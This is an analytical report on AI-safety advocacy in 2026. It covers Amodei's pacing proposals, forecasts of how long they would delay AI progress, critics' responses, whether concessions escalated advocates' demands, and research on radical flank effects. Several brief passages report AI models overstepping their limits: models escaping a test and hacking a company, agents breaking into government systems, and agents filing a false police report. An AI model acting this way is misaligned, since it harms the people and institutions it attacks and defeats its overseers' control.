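The next day, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used its model to estimate how far each of these measures would delay two milestones (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The first is AI that can do all AI research as well as the best humans, and the second is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

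| Measure | Delay to the first milestone | Delay to the second |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it keeps to it throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| A legal wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week training delay has the least effect. In Lifland's model, it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic postponed one training run and kept doing research. Amodei admits in his notes that smaller internal experiments continued and would make up some, but not most, of the lost time.

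Waiting periods cause more delay because they apply again to each new model, but the delays don't simply add up. In both versions, the first milestone slips by roughly one waiting period and the second by up to two, presumably because the company can keep working with its older models during the wait.

These are medians of very wide ranges. The figures for the legal wait also rest on the generous assumption that it covers every small improvement to a model, whereas Amodei would apply it only to models with significantly greater capabilities. The project favors a pause, so it has no reason to make his plan look good. But its forecasters rate the 14-day wait as "non-negligible", and they praise waiting periods, an idea they had written about before he did.

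Amodei had said in September that an extra year or two would make a large difference. If Lifland is right, the waiting period in the law Amodei wants would add less than six months, and what Anthropic has done on its own would add about a month. The other four principles might add more. Nobody has estimated how long a government agency would delay a model it judged unsafe, and a single refusal could last longer than all the waiting periods together.

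Lifland's deeper disagreement with Amodei is about how much time safety research needs. Amodei writes as though the right choices at home could make the risk very small. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe, and Amodei himself puts America's lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most, and often less. That lead is almost long enough for the United States to slow down by itself for a year or so, but a slowdown of many years would require an agreement with China, and a domestic speed limit would at best be practice for one. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that America is serious, then negotiate. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as he could without falling behind.

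### Answers to the second essay

Casar replied the same night. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," he wrote, pointing to the bill he and Sanders already had. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the non-profit CivAI, thought the waiting periods were too short. Yoon said that Amodei had come out against AI that builds its own successors, but that Amodei's policies would let the industry get "dangerously close to the line" and would not stop progress from speeding up dramatically.

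Two more researchers at the AI Futures Project, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, objected to judging models one at a time. Since scientists can't reliably tell how dangerous a model will be, they argued, a regulator would approve risky work, and companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". The project would rather cap the computing power a company may spend on AI research, which an inspector can measure without settling whether any particular model is safe. Anthropic's experience supports their argument, as the company had struggled since February to show whether its models were above or below its thresholds. Lifland still wants the government to have the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh risks they profit from taking.

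Bullock said he liked the essay. He also said that Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions", and that he would start to see it as a basically good actor again if it put real resources behind a strong bill.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, gave a harsher reading. It took its title from Anthropic's share sale on 19 November, eleven days before the essay. The post pointed out that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date, and that nobody outside would see the day training starts. Models that earn money had come out on time, including two on 9 November. The shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the news, though the post concedes that index funds had to buy the stock that day and that the essay may have had little to do with the rise. An embedded evaluator could check the training dates, which is one practical reason to want evaluators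 who can publish what they find.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports objections from the other side by Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up. He thought Amodei had spent pages on how to make AI behave and none on how to make the officials who could shut it down behave. He also expected that regulating the largest companies would let them write the rules and keep others out. The first objection is a good one, and Amodei only partly answers it by asking for a well-defined procedure in place of secret judgement calls.

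Other companies gave him mixed support. A few hours later, Altman and Brockman published their own proposal, which called for flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system could become. Google, whose research chief had liked the direction in September, had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

### Before and after

The positions that critics held before 12 September can now be set beside what they wanted by early December.

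| Critic | Before 12 September | By early December | Did the demand escalate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders | A moratorium on data centres | A ban on superintelligence and a pause until federal rules exist | No, since nobody had granted the moratorium |
| PauseAI | Company heads to back a pause, then a treaty | A pause | No |
| Fight for the Future | Limits on AI in surveillance and war | Strict regulation of AI companies | No, since Amodei offered nothing on its earlier demand |
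| Karpf | Regulation that changes companies' incentives | Enforcement by government | No |
| AI Futures Project | Waiting periods, among other ideas | Longer waiting periods, and a pause in AI research | Unknown |
| CivAI | Unknown | Limits tighter than a 60-to-90-day wait | Unknown |

Sanders did ask for more than he had that spring, and the ban bill is a much larger demand than a moratorium on data centres. But the increase came after a month of alarming news, and no one had made a concession on data centres, so it can't count as a response to a concession.

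The AI Futures Project is the hardest case to judge. It had written in favour of waiting periods, and when Amodei proposed one, it asked for a longer one. This would clearly be an escalation if the project had earlier said 60 days was enough. Lifland doesn't say that it had, and he calls the proposal "a good first step", so developers can expect the project to ask for more.

Mowshowitz's demands grew after the Hugging Face attack. Before it, he opposed forcing companies to slow down because the tools were poor and the time wasn't right. Afterwards, he thought OpenAI in particular might need to halt and fix its models. The attack was a specific new fact, and it came before any company head had conceded anything.

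The concession of 12 September produced no clear escalation among the critics whose earlier demands are known, but it didn't produce much goodwill either. Most of the people who praised it, including Bullock and Lifland, attached a condition to their praise. This is roughly what one would expect from the psychologist Charles Osgood's plan for returning concessions when the other side doubts that a concession is real, and the October draft gave them a reason to doubt this one.

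### Did the criticism move Anthropic?

Anthropic decided on the training delay before any of the November criticism, though the delay looks like an answer to critics. In its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, the company said it had "recently" decided to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month, to protect the model's weights from theft. Tech Trenches found the passage among the risks disclosed to investors. The decision did come after September's criticism, and Anthropic may have felt obliged to slow down because it had just told the world to do so. Amodei's explanation is that the next generation of models needed better safety and security than Anthropic had.

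The origin of the 14-day wait is also unclear. Outside researchers had proposed such waits before Anthropic adopted a short one, but there is no sign that anyone had been pressing the company for it.

Criticism most plausibly worked on the issue of preemption. In October, Anthropic's lobbyists were promoting a bill that would override certain state laws and restrict the government's ability to block models. After Calvin objected, Amodei wrote in November that states should be largely free to adopt stronger protections and that the government should be able to stop even internal use of a model. He also promised to make passing such a law one of his top priorities.

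Most of this took Anthropic back to Amodei's position before the draft. He had opposed a ban on state laws in 2025, and in June he had asked for a power to block unsafe models. His support for extending oversight to companies' training and internal use of models goes further than his June request. So the October criticism may have helped return Anthropic to a position it had been about to give up, and go somewhat beyond it. The company has set all of this out in an essay, which is easier to revise than a training schedule, and as of early December its lobbyists had not yet backed a bill.

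## Have advocates' demands grown since 2023, and why?

In March 2023 the best-known demand on AI developers was a six-month pause. In November 2026 four nonprofits asked a court to stop five companies from building anything more capable than what they already had. Seven public demands show how advocates' positions changed from the first to the second.

| Date | Who asked | The request | How long it would last |
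|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | Future of Life Institute and signatories | That all labs "immediately pause" training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | "At least 6 months" |
| 22 October 2025 | Future of Life Institute and signatories | "A prohibition on the development of superintelligence" | Until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it |
| March 2026 | A coalition of individuals and organisations, in the Pro-Human AI Declaration | The same prohibition, with 32 other principles | On the same conditions |
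| 3 September 2026 | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development | The ban is permanent; the pause lasts until a federal regulator has set rules |
| 29 September 2026 | More than 60 organisations and experts | "An immediate global moratorium" on developing, deploying and selling frontier AI | Until five conditions are met |
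| By October 2026 | Team Human, a campaign led by YouTube creators | "A global slowdown through international agreements" | No end stated |
| 12 November 2026 | Four nonprofits, in a lawsuit | A court order against developing or deploying any model more capable than each company's current best | Until guardrails are in place |

The halts that advocates demand have become longer. But the demands also differ in what they would stop, and by that measure the first was among the strictest. Every leading lab wanted to train something more powerful than GPT-4, so the 2023 pause would have affected all of them. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that the pause would not affect most AI research or products already on sale.

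The 2025 prohibition concerned a kind of system that nobody had built. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, expected in 2025 to reach superintelligence in ten years. It could have accepted the ban and carried on as before until the 2030s. If it now expects to get there in two years, accepting the same ban would mean giving up most of its plans.

By contrast, Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* that the plaintiffs in the lawsuit want to freeze each company at its most capable current model. This resembles the 2023 letter's demand, but the limit has risen as the technology has advanced, so the companies would keep everything they have built since. PauseAI's limit is still GPT-4.

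### The same groups over time

The Future of Life Institute published the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement and helped launch the declaration, but it asked for less in between. No lab had paused by September 2023, when the six months ran out, and the institute called for regulation instead in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). A month later, the institute and Encode Justice published a joint letter on AI licensing that asked for three specific American policies. In February 2024, the institute joined The Elders, a group of former world leaders, in a letter that listed ungoverned AI alongside climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons.

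The proposed prohibition of October 2025 followed two years of milder requests. One signatory wrote in Asia Times that it was an "unequivocal call for a global ban" rather than a temporary pause. That overstates it, because the text allows the ban to be lifted if there is scientific consensus and public support, though nobody has specified how to measure either. The 2023 letter set a similar condition, that people should develop powerful AI systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. The institute's aim seems to have changed less than its request. Under the four-question rule, the change from a pause to a prohibition isn't an escalation, since no lab had granted the pause.

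*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats the prohibition on superintelligence almost word for word, then covers children's safety, jobs, personal data and other issues. The coalition wrote it over several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement of shared principles on AI*. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation, then added eight policies on workers' rights. Coalitions tend to produce long lists because each member brings its own issue. A developer that accepted the superintelligence clause would have met one of the declaration's 33 principles, and the other 32 wouldn't be new demands.

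PauseAI's demands have changed least. It made smaller requests of Google in 2025 but never dropped its 2024 proposal for a halt. MIRI's position is also old. In a 2023 TIME article, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs and a cap on computing power that governments would lower as training methods improved. A lower cap today would be part of his original demand.

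ControlAI has changed what it campaigns on. Its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, calls for a prohibition on superintelligent AI. The press coverage displayed there includes an NBC story about watermarks for deepfakes and a December 2025 Guardian story about British parliamentarians who wanted the most powerful systems regulated. Prohibition is a bigger request than watermarks or regulation. But deepfakes are a separate issue, and Britain still has no law of the kind those parliamentarians wanted, so ControlAI hasn't won one concession and then asked for another.

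Public Citizen, one of the plaintiffs in the lawsuit, has been asking for a halt almost as long as the Future of Life Institute. In May 2023 the White House announced $140 million for AI research institutes and said that several developers would let the public evaluate their models. Public Citizen's *White House Action to Rein In AI a Good First Step* (2023) called the plan useful but insufficient. Common Dreams' *As White House Unveils Plan, A Fresh Call* reported that the group's president, Robert Weissman, wanted a moratorium on deploying new generative AI until robust regulation was in place. The order that Public Citizen now seeks is stronger in that it covers development as well as deployment, but weaker in that it would allow new models no more capable than existing ones. Congress never passed the moratorium, so the group's new demand doesn't follow a concession either.

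### A bill that narrowed

Sanders's demands grew fastest. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres. On 3 September he and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and forced dissolution for companies. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, though it describes the demand for a pause as "renewed".

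Sanders and Casar announced the bill nine days before the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed that AI should slow down, so that agreement can't have caused the announcement. They introduced the bill on 23 September, eleven days after the agreement, with a changed definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their first summary, had included any system able to "match or exceed" people "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A lawyer could have argued that this covered Astra, which OpenAI released on the day of the announcement and which its president, Greg Brockman, thought might qualify as human-level AI. The introduced version covered only AI that "exceeds" people "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

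The demand became milder in this respect just after developers made their largest concession yet. The drafters were probably correcting an overbroad definition rather than rewarding the concession. Casar also emphasised that the bill would immediately halt AI that develops new AI in place of humans, which he had not mentioned on 3 September. Still, a developer who thinks every concession leads to a larger demand would have predicted a tougher definition.

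### Did concessions raise the demands?

The months before each demand contained both concessions and reasons for alarm.

| Demand | Concessions shortly before | Incidents and capability gains shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | OpenAI's remark that outside review might become important | GPT-4's release a week earlier |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Developers' safety frameworks; California's SB 53 | GPT-5's release in August |
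| Pro-Human Declaration, March 2026 | The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic say they would slow if others did; Anthropic drops its promise to pause | A new Anthropic model comes close to the company's threshold for AI research |
| Ban bill, 3 September 2026 | The July letter by AI company employees | Break-ins by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models; Astra's release |
| Moratorium call, 29 September 2026 | Company heads agree to slow down | News that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government system |
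| Team Human, by October 2026 | The same | The same |
| Lawsuit, November 2026 | The White House Accord; OpenAI's statement that it had paused training its most capable models | Reports of agents breaking into government databases and submitting a false police report |

The advocates behind five of these seven demands used the developers' own words. Signatories of the 2023 letter quoted OpenAI's view that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and replied, "That point is now." The 60-odd organisations called developers' acceptance of a slowdown "a significant admission" in their joint statement, reproduced in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026). Team Human's *#TeamHuman* says that the heads of all four leading companies are now calling for a slowdown, which overstates the position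 of Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who had only approved of the direction. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit rely on company warnings throughout, and their lawyer, Matthew Platkin, demanded that the companies "match their rhetoric with action", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*.

This is the best evidence that concessions increase demands. These advocates treat developers' statements as testimony from people who know the technology and have no obvious reason to exaggerate its dangers. This isn't the ratchet effect, because none of them argues that developers gave way easily and can therefore give more. A developer could avoid supplying such testimony only by keeping quiet about the risks, which would leave the public knowing less about them.

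*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, cites pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if they couldn't operate safely, and presents the bill as holding the companies to their word. The bill's pause resembles a demand that the companies keep an old promise, although Congress would impose it on everyone without waiting for a company to miss its own standard. The ban goes well beyond anything the companies promised. Campaigners also use broken promises. The campaign page *Do not accept* lists the things that AI companies have supposedly signed the public up for, and prints Anthropic's old promise to pause with a line through it.

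In 2023 and 2024, developers signed the first White House pledges, published their scaling policies and made the Seoul commitments. The Future of Life Institute moved from calling for a pause to calling for regulation and licensing, and PauseAI kept asking for a halt. After the veto of SB 1047, its sponsors came back with a smaller bill. None of these groups answered the companies' promises with a larger demand, which suggests that concessions alone aren't enough to raise demands, though a larger demand might have taken longer to appear.

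### Did events raise them?

Alarming events seem to explain the recent burst of demands better. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the senator's office cited the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to justify the bill. One of the Team Human creators said he was signing because hundreds of AI models had escaped a test and hacked a real company.

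Florida's demands on OpenAI grew in a similar way. In June 2026 the state's attorney general sued the company over ChatGPT's effects on children and accused it of misrepresenting how safe the product was. In September, after the break-ins, Florida asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI hadn't conceded the first demand when Florida made this much larger one. OpenAI then replied that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to the Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The four nonprofits still named OpenAI in their November suit, and nobody had promised the company that pausing would keep it out of court.

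Capability gains, like incidents, can lead advocates to demand more. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, while working with Claude. Days later Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, warned that "superintelligence is arriving". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* describes the response, including Representative Yassamin Ansari's call to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Because Wang's warning was also a kind of admission, this example doesn't fully separate the effect of events from the effect of developers' concessions.

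The same events can lead to demands of different sizes. On 21 September 2026, after the same break-ins, 22 political leaders, including the heads of government of Germany, Canada and Australia, asked for mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluations and perhaps a new UN institution (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Eight days later, the civil society groups called for all development and sales to stop. Both the leaders and the groups cited the danger of advanced AI outpacing its safeguards.

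### Did new groups bring their own demands?

Much of the change in the table comes from who was making the demands. About 31,800 people signed the 2023 letter, and more than 134,000 have signed the 2025 statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories of the later statement the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The Pro-Human Declaration, which calls for prohibiting the most ambitious form of advanced AI, has the support of Steve Bannon and of Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama. Mustafa Suleyman, who is building advanced AI as head of Microsoft's AI division, also signed it.

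The organisations behind the September moratorium call work on digital rights, labour, education, racial justice and the environment. They had long asked for binding rules without success, and now wanted development to stop until those rules existed. The Heat Initiative, another plaintiff in the lawsuit, campaigns for children's safety online. Its chief executive, Brooke Istook, said that if companies lost control of their systems, the protections the group had spent years fighting for wouldn't be enough. For groups like these, a halt is a way to defend an older cause rather than an escalation of an earlier demand.

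New groups haven't always brought stronger demands. Mario Joos, Oliver Gilpin and Drew Spartz founded Team Human, and the Center for AI Safety has promised to deliver the group's signatures to lawmakers, according to Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026). In its pledge, Team Human asks only for a slowdown by international agreement, close to what several company heads had just endorsed. In its longer plan, which people who sign the pledge may not have read, it also wants governments to track specialised chips and supports the conditional ban on superintelligence.

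### What the dates can show

Four of the six demands that followed the pause letter came in the four and a half months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in late July 2026, a period that covers about a tenth of the time since the letter. If the six had fallen at random, the chance of at least four landing in that period would be well under 1%, so something that happened that summer probably contributed. But AI company employees published their letter about pacing in the same weeks as the disclosure, and the calculation can't separate the effects of the two. The company heads also said they were reacting to the attack, so it probably caused both their concessions and the demands.

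The calculation also treats the four as separate decisions, although advocates read and cite one another; Team Human, for instance, links to the Future of Life Institute's statement. The table also favours large, well-publicised demands, and the most recent of these are the easiest to remember. The rise would look less steep if the table included PauseAI's 2024 treaty proposal or *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), a milder appeal from the Global Call for AI Red Lines that came a month before the superintelligence statement.

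Publication dates also lag behind decisions. The coalition behind the Pro-Human Declaration needed several workshops to write it, so Anthropic's policy change a few weeks before publication may have had no influence on it. Dates can still rule out causes that came too late, as the company heads' agreement did for Sanders's bill. Showing that a concession raised a demand would require a case in which a developer gave a named group what it had asked for, during a few months when little else happened, and the group then asked for more. None of the seven cases comes close.

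## Do extreme demands help or hurt moderate ones?

People who want developers to publish their safety tests share a movement with people who want AI development to stop. In 1975 Jo Freeman described a similar mixture among American feminists, and wrote that revolutionary groups formed a "radical flank" against which other women's organisations "could appear respectable". Association with radicals can also hurt moderates. *The Radical Flank Revisited* (Grandy and Hiatt, 2023) reports that when radical opponents of abortion burned down clinics, politicians used the arson to discredit moderate anti-abortion groups as well.

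In *Radical Flank Effects*, the sociologist Herbert Haines uses the title term whether radicals help moderates or hurt them. He calls a group radical or moderate according to how legitimate its aims, language and methods seem to outsiders, so a group can become moderate without changing. Grandy and Hiatt give the example of the NAACP, which pursued civil rights through law and politics. Many people thought it radical until the Black Panther Party began its armed patrols.

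### Money and sympathy

Waging Nonviolence (2022), a website about protest, describes how Haines tested the effect in 1984 by tracking donations to the seven main American civil rights organisations from 1952 to 1970. He looked at income from outside the movement, and Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, lists its sources as individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies and government. The moderate groups' income rose as black radicals became prominent, which suggests that the radicals did not frighten these donors off.

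In the 1960s, television also showed police violence against peaceful marchers, and Congress passed major civil rights laws. Either could have attracted donations. The causation may also be reversed, because a group losing attention to moderates may turn to extreme methods to win it back.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) avoided these problems with two online experiments on 2,772 people. Each person read about two groups in the same movement. The second was always the same moderate group, which campaigned peacefully against cruelty on factory farms in one experiment and about global warming in the other. The researchers varied the description of the first group. In the animal experiment, it wanted either better farm conditions or an end to all human use of animals, and it either marched peacefully or blocked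 traffic and threw blood and entrails over meat trucks. In the climate experiment, the radical version wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year, or threw stones at the cars of oil company employees.

The table gives average support for the moderate group. The two experiments used different scales.

| What people first read about the other group | Animal experiment | Climate experiment |
|---|---|---|
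| Moderate methods, moderate demands | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical methods, moderate demands | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Moderate methods, radical demands | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical methods, radical demands | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical methods raised support for the moderates in both experiments, but the effect was small, about a seventh of the usual spread in people's answers. Radical demands made no reliable difference to support in either. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public trusts what a group does more than what it writes in a mission statement.

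In the animal experiment, using radical methods lost a group about four times as much support as the moderates gained, and making radical demands lost it about twice as much again. Support for the wider cause stayed about the same.

PauseAI demands a halt but uses lawful methods, so it resembles the third row of the table, where the moderates' gain was too small to distinguish from chance. On this evidence, a demand to stop AI development does little to make outside audits look reasonable to the public. Cialdini's door-in-the-face experiments support this conclusion, since the technique worked only when the same person made both requests.

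Some evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Britain, where the protest group Just Stop Oil spent a week in November 2022 blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protests for *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024). People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, within two weeks. But a United Nations climate summit was taking place at the same time, and following it closely may have made people both more aware of the protests and more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

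### When association does damage

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether extreme methods damage the cause as well as the people using them. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three experiments, on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests, in which extreme tactics damaged both. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two later studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which blockades and spray paint turned people against the activists but not against the climate movement. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports one experiment in which radicals raised support for the moderates and another in which they only reduced support for themselves.

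Moderates may be able to influence whether extreme demands help or hurt them. *They're going too far* describes an experiment on 1,407 Austrian adults in which moderate climate activists gained support by publicly distancing themselves from the radicals.

Grandy and Hiatt found a clearer case of harm, in official decisions rather than opinions. They studied 778 applications for American hydroelectric licences from 1987 to 2019. Some applications drew formal objections from environmental groups, some drew protests, and about 12% drew both. Where state law let regulators use their own judgement, drawing both delayed a licence by 90%, or about four years on the average wait. Where the law limited their discretion, licences that had drawn both were issued 33% faster.

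Grandy and Hiatt argue that a regulator with room for judgement gets blamed for a bad decision and can end the trouble by granting what the moderates ask. A regulator with little room can pass the blame to the legislators who wrote the law, and they can easily dismiss everyone as an extremist. However, the finding that extreme demands hurt moderate ones rests on few cases. Regulators had little freedom in only 187 applications, and if 12% of those drew both kinds of opposition, that is about 22 applications.

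American AI advocates mostly lobby legislators, and no federal agency yet has the power to block a model. If the hydroelectric result carries over, this is the setting where radicals are most likely to hurt moderates, and a licensing agency like the one Amodei proposed in November would make radicals more useful.

### Why a company settles with the moderates

A company may prefer to deal with moderates because of what radicals threaten to do. In Baron and Diermeier's models, the same group both threatens and rewards a company. *The Industrial Organization of Private Politics* (Baron 2012) has one group make the threats and another offer the rewards, and *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron, Neale and Rao 2016) works out how much companies would then concede.

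Suppose Larkfield has a rival, Quillon. Open Record will work with only one of them, and its endorsement is worth 1 unit to either company. A more radical group, Full Stop, will then do 5 units of harm to the company Open Record doesn't choose. The company that wins the endorsement gains 1 and avoids losing 5, so each will offer Open Record safety measures costing up to 6. Without Full Stop, neither would offer more than 1. If Full Stop could do 8 units of harm, the offers would rise to 9, and Open Record would get the whole increase without threatening anyone.

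Settling doesn't help Larkfield in this version. If it wins, it gives up 6 units for an endorsement worth 1 and ends up 5 worse off, the same as the company that Full Stop attacks. Larkfield does better if the companies don't know which of them Open Record prefers, because a lower offer might then win. If that preference could be worth up to 2 units in either direction, each company offers 4, and the winner ends up 3 worse off instead of 5.

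In return, the moderates owe the company their endorsement and some protection from other critics, but they don't control those critics. PETA, an animal rights group, worked with McDonald's on animal welfare for nine years. Baron and colleagues recount that a more extreme group, the Animal Rights Militia, still attacked two of the chain's Californian restaurants in 2004. In 2009 PETA itself ended the truce over how suppliers slaughtered chickens and launched a campaign called "McCruelty". *Self‐Regulation and the Market for Activism* analyses a market in which no activist can make a binding promise not to campaign. In that market, a company can protect itself only by improving until a campaign is no longer worth the activists' effort.

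The model also gives moderates a reason to help fund the radicals, since a stronger threat brings moderates better offers. Baron and colleagues had people play the roles online in an invented dispute about internet privacy. Participants playing companies offered more when the threat was greater, and those playing donors moved money from the cooperative group to the confrontational one. They moved more money when they cared about what the two groups achieved together.

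Participants also favoured the company that already had a privacy policy, so that company could offer less. Real boycotts more often target reputable companies, perhaps because campaigners need publicity and these participants didn't.

This argument is weaker for AI because the advocates may pose too small a threat to developers. PauseAI's protests embarrass developers, but there is no sign that they have driven customers away. Advocates who want a halt threaten developers mainly through the laws they might eventually win, and developers would discount that threat if they thought Congress would ignore those advocates.

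### Should AI safety build a mass movement?

Some advocates think AI safety needs large numbers of ordinary supporters. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* makes the fullest case against this. It appeared two weeks before Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025.

Leicht's main argument is that useful AI policy changes with the technology, while a mass movement has to keep asking for the same thing. A movement built in 2023 around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would have an unworkable demand today. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see deaths fall, but nobody can see the risk of an AI catastrophe falling, so leaders can't easily persuade supporters to change the demand. Leicht expects such a movement to drift towards causes that are easier to campaign on, such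 as jobs, the environment or dislike of technology companies.

He also thinks that an organised movement would undermine existing support. In his view, the Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws because senators believed that the opposition was spontaneous. If well-funded groups had already been building a movement on the populist right, supporters of the ban could have called the opposition manufactured.

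Leicht accepts that radical flanks can help moderates, but only when the public sees the two as clearly separate. He doubts that this is possible in AI safety, where the same donors may fund protesters and policy researchers. The Austrian experiment supports his view that distance helps. Simpson and colleagues' results do not fully support it, because their moderates benefited without disowning the radicals. But those groups were fictional, had different names and shared no donors, and no opponent was trying to link them. In AI, opponents do link radicals with moderates, as the Internet Governance Project did when it treated the signatories of the pause letter and Anthropic as one camp.

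In 2023, an organiser argued for a popular campaign, saying that AI safety groups had put nearly all their effort into working inside companies and governments and had barely tried outside pressure. The organiser argued that "Pause AI" is short and hard to twist into something harmful, whereas companies can bend a call for "regulation" or "alignment" to suit themselves. The demand would also require developers to show that their models are safe, and politicians and officials could work out the details later. The organiser's model was animal advocacy, where the Good Food Institute celebrated an investment by the meat company Tyson in alternatives to slaughter while The Humane League attacked Tyson on social media.

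This answers part of Leicht's first argument, because a demand for a halt until AI is safe doesn't go out of date the way a threshold does. His worry about drift remains. One organiser with PauseAI in Australia estimates that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints against AI. The branch deals with this by bringing its meetings with politicians back to extinction. That may become harder as the membership grows.

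Another objection is that skilled politicians or companies will take over whatever movement amateurs build. Critics cite America's Interstate Commerce Commission, which was supposed to restrain railway companies but may have helped them suppress competition. An AI treaty could likewise end up serving developers if they won an exemption for their own "safety research". PauseAI's organisers reply that a single clear demand and well-trained members make this harder. They describe a case in which a volunteer proposed ethical investment guidelines and, within minutes, a colleague with experience of climate campaigns warned that companies might use them as cover.

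A third view is that both kinds of advocacy should exist, but different people should do them. One advocate thinks PauseAI's goal is mistaken but still wants the group to exist, arguing that officials compromise with a polite movement when ignoring it would drive people towards an angrier one, as happened with Gandhi and Martin Luther King. The claim that every successful movement had an angrier fringe is too strong, because people forget movements that had one and failed. Another commenter pointed out that King defended sit-ins and marches that blocked streets, so he was not a safe alternative to direct action.

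This plan also requires moderates to disown the radicals in public while welcoming them in private. If officials find out, they will stop seeing the moderates as a reasonable alternative to the radicals.

Even groups that want to stay separate may struggle to do so. PauseAI and PauseAI US are different organisations with different leaders. One critic objected to how the leader of PauseAI US attacked people online, and refused to donate to either group while they shared a name. This is a single donor's decision, but it is the kind of negative flank effect Leicht predicted.

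### Evidence from AI itself

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people who hear a demand to halt AI become more or less likely to support milder measures, such as audits. Nor has anyone shown that protests outside developers' offices changed the donations or political access that moderate groups receive. Everything above about AI is inferred from other political causes.

In the week after the pause letter, YouGov found that between 58% and 61% of Americans supported a pause, depending on the wording. Another group repeated the question and found 51% support. Answering a poll commits people to nothing, and these results are more than three years old. Still, they make it odd to call the demand radical by Haines's definition, at least among the public. It is radical to developers and much of Congress, so any flank effect in AI may work more on officials and company staff than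 on voters.

The employees' letter of July 2026, which used "pace" instead of "pause", is a possible example. "Pace" may have sounded moderate because "pause" was already familiar, which would be a benefit of the radical flank. Or the earlier campaigns may have made "pause" so awkward that employees had to avoid it. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by varying only the word and whether people first read about PauseAI.

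### A movement can ask for more when no group does

Suppose ten campaigners are outside Larkfield's office. Eight are from Open Record and want published tests, which would be a burden of 1 unit on Larkfield. Two are from Full Stop and want a halt, which would be a burden of 20. The average demand is 4.8. Larkfield publishes its tests, the eight go home, and the average demand rises to 20.

The crowd has shrunk by four fifths and nobody in it has changed their mind, but a manager watching from the window would think the movement had answered a concession by quadrupling its demands. Under the four-question rule this is not escalation, because the people asking for a halt are not the people who asked for the tests. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a refusal by Larkfield would increase the movement's demands if it led Open Record's supporters to give up and join Full Stop.

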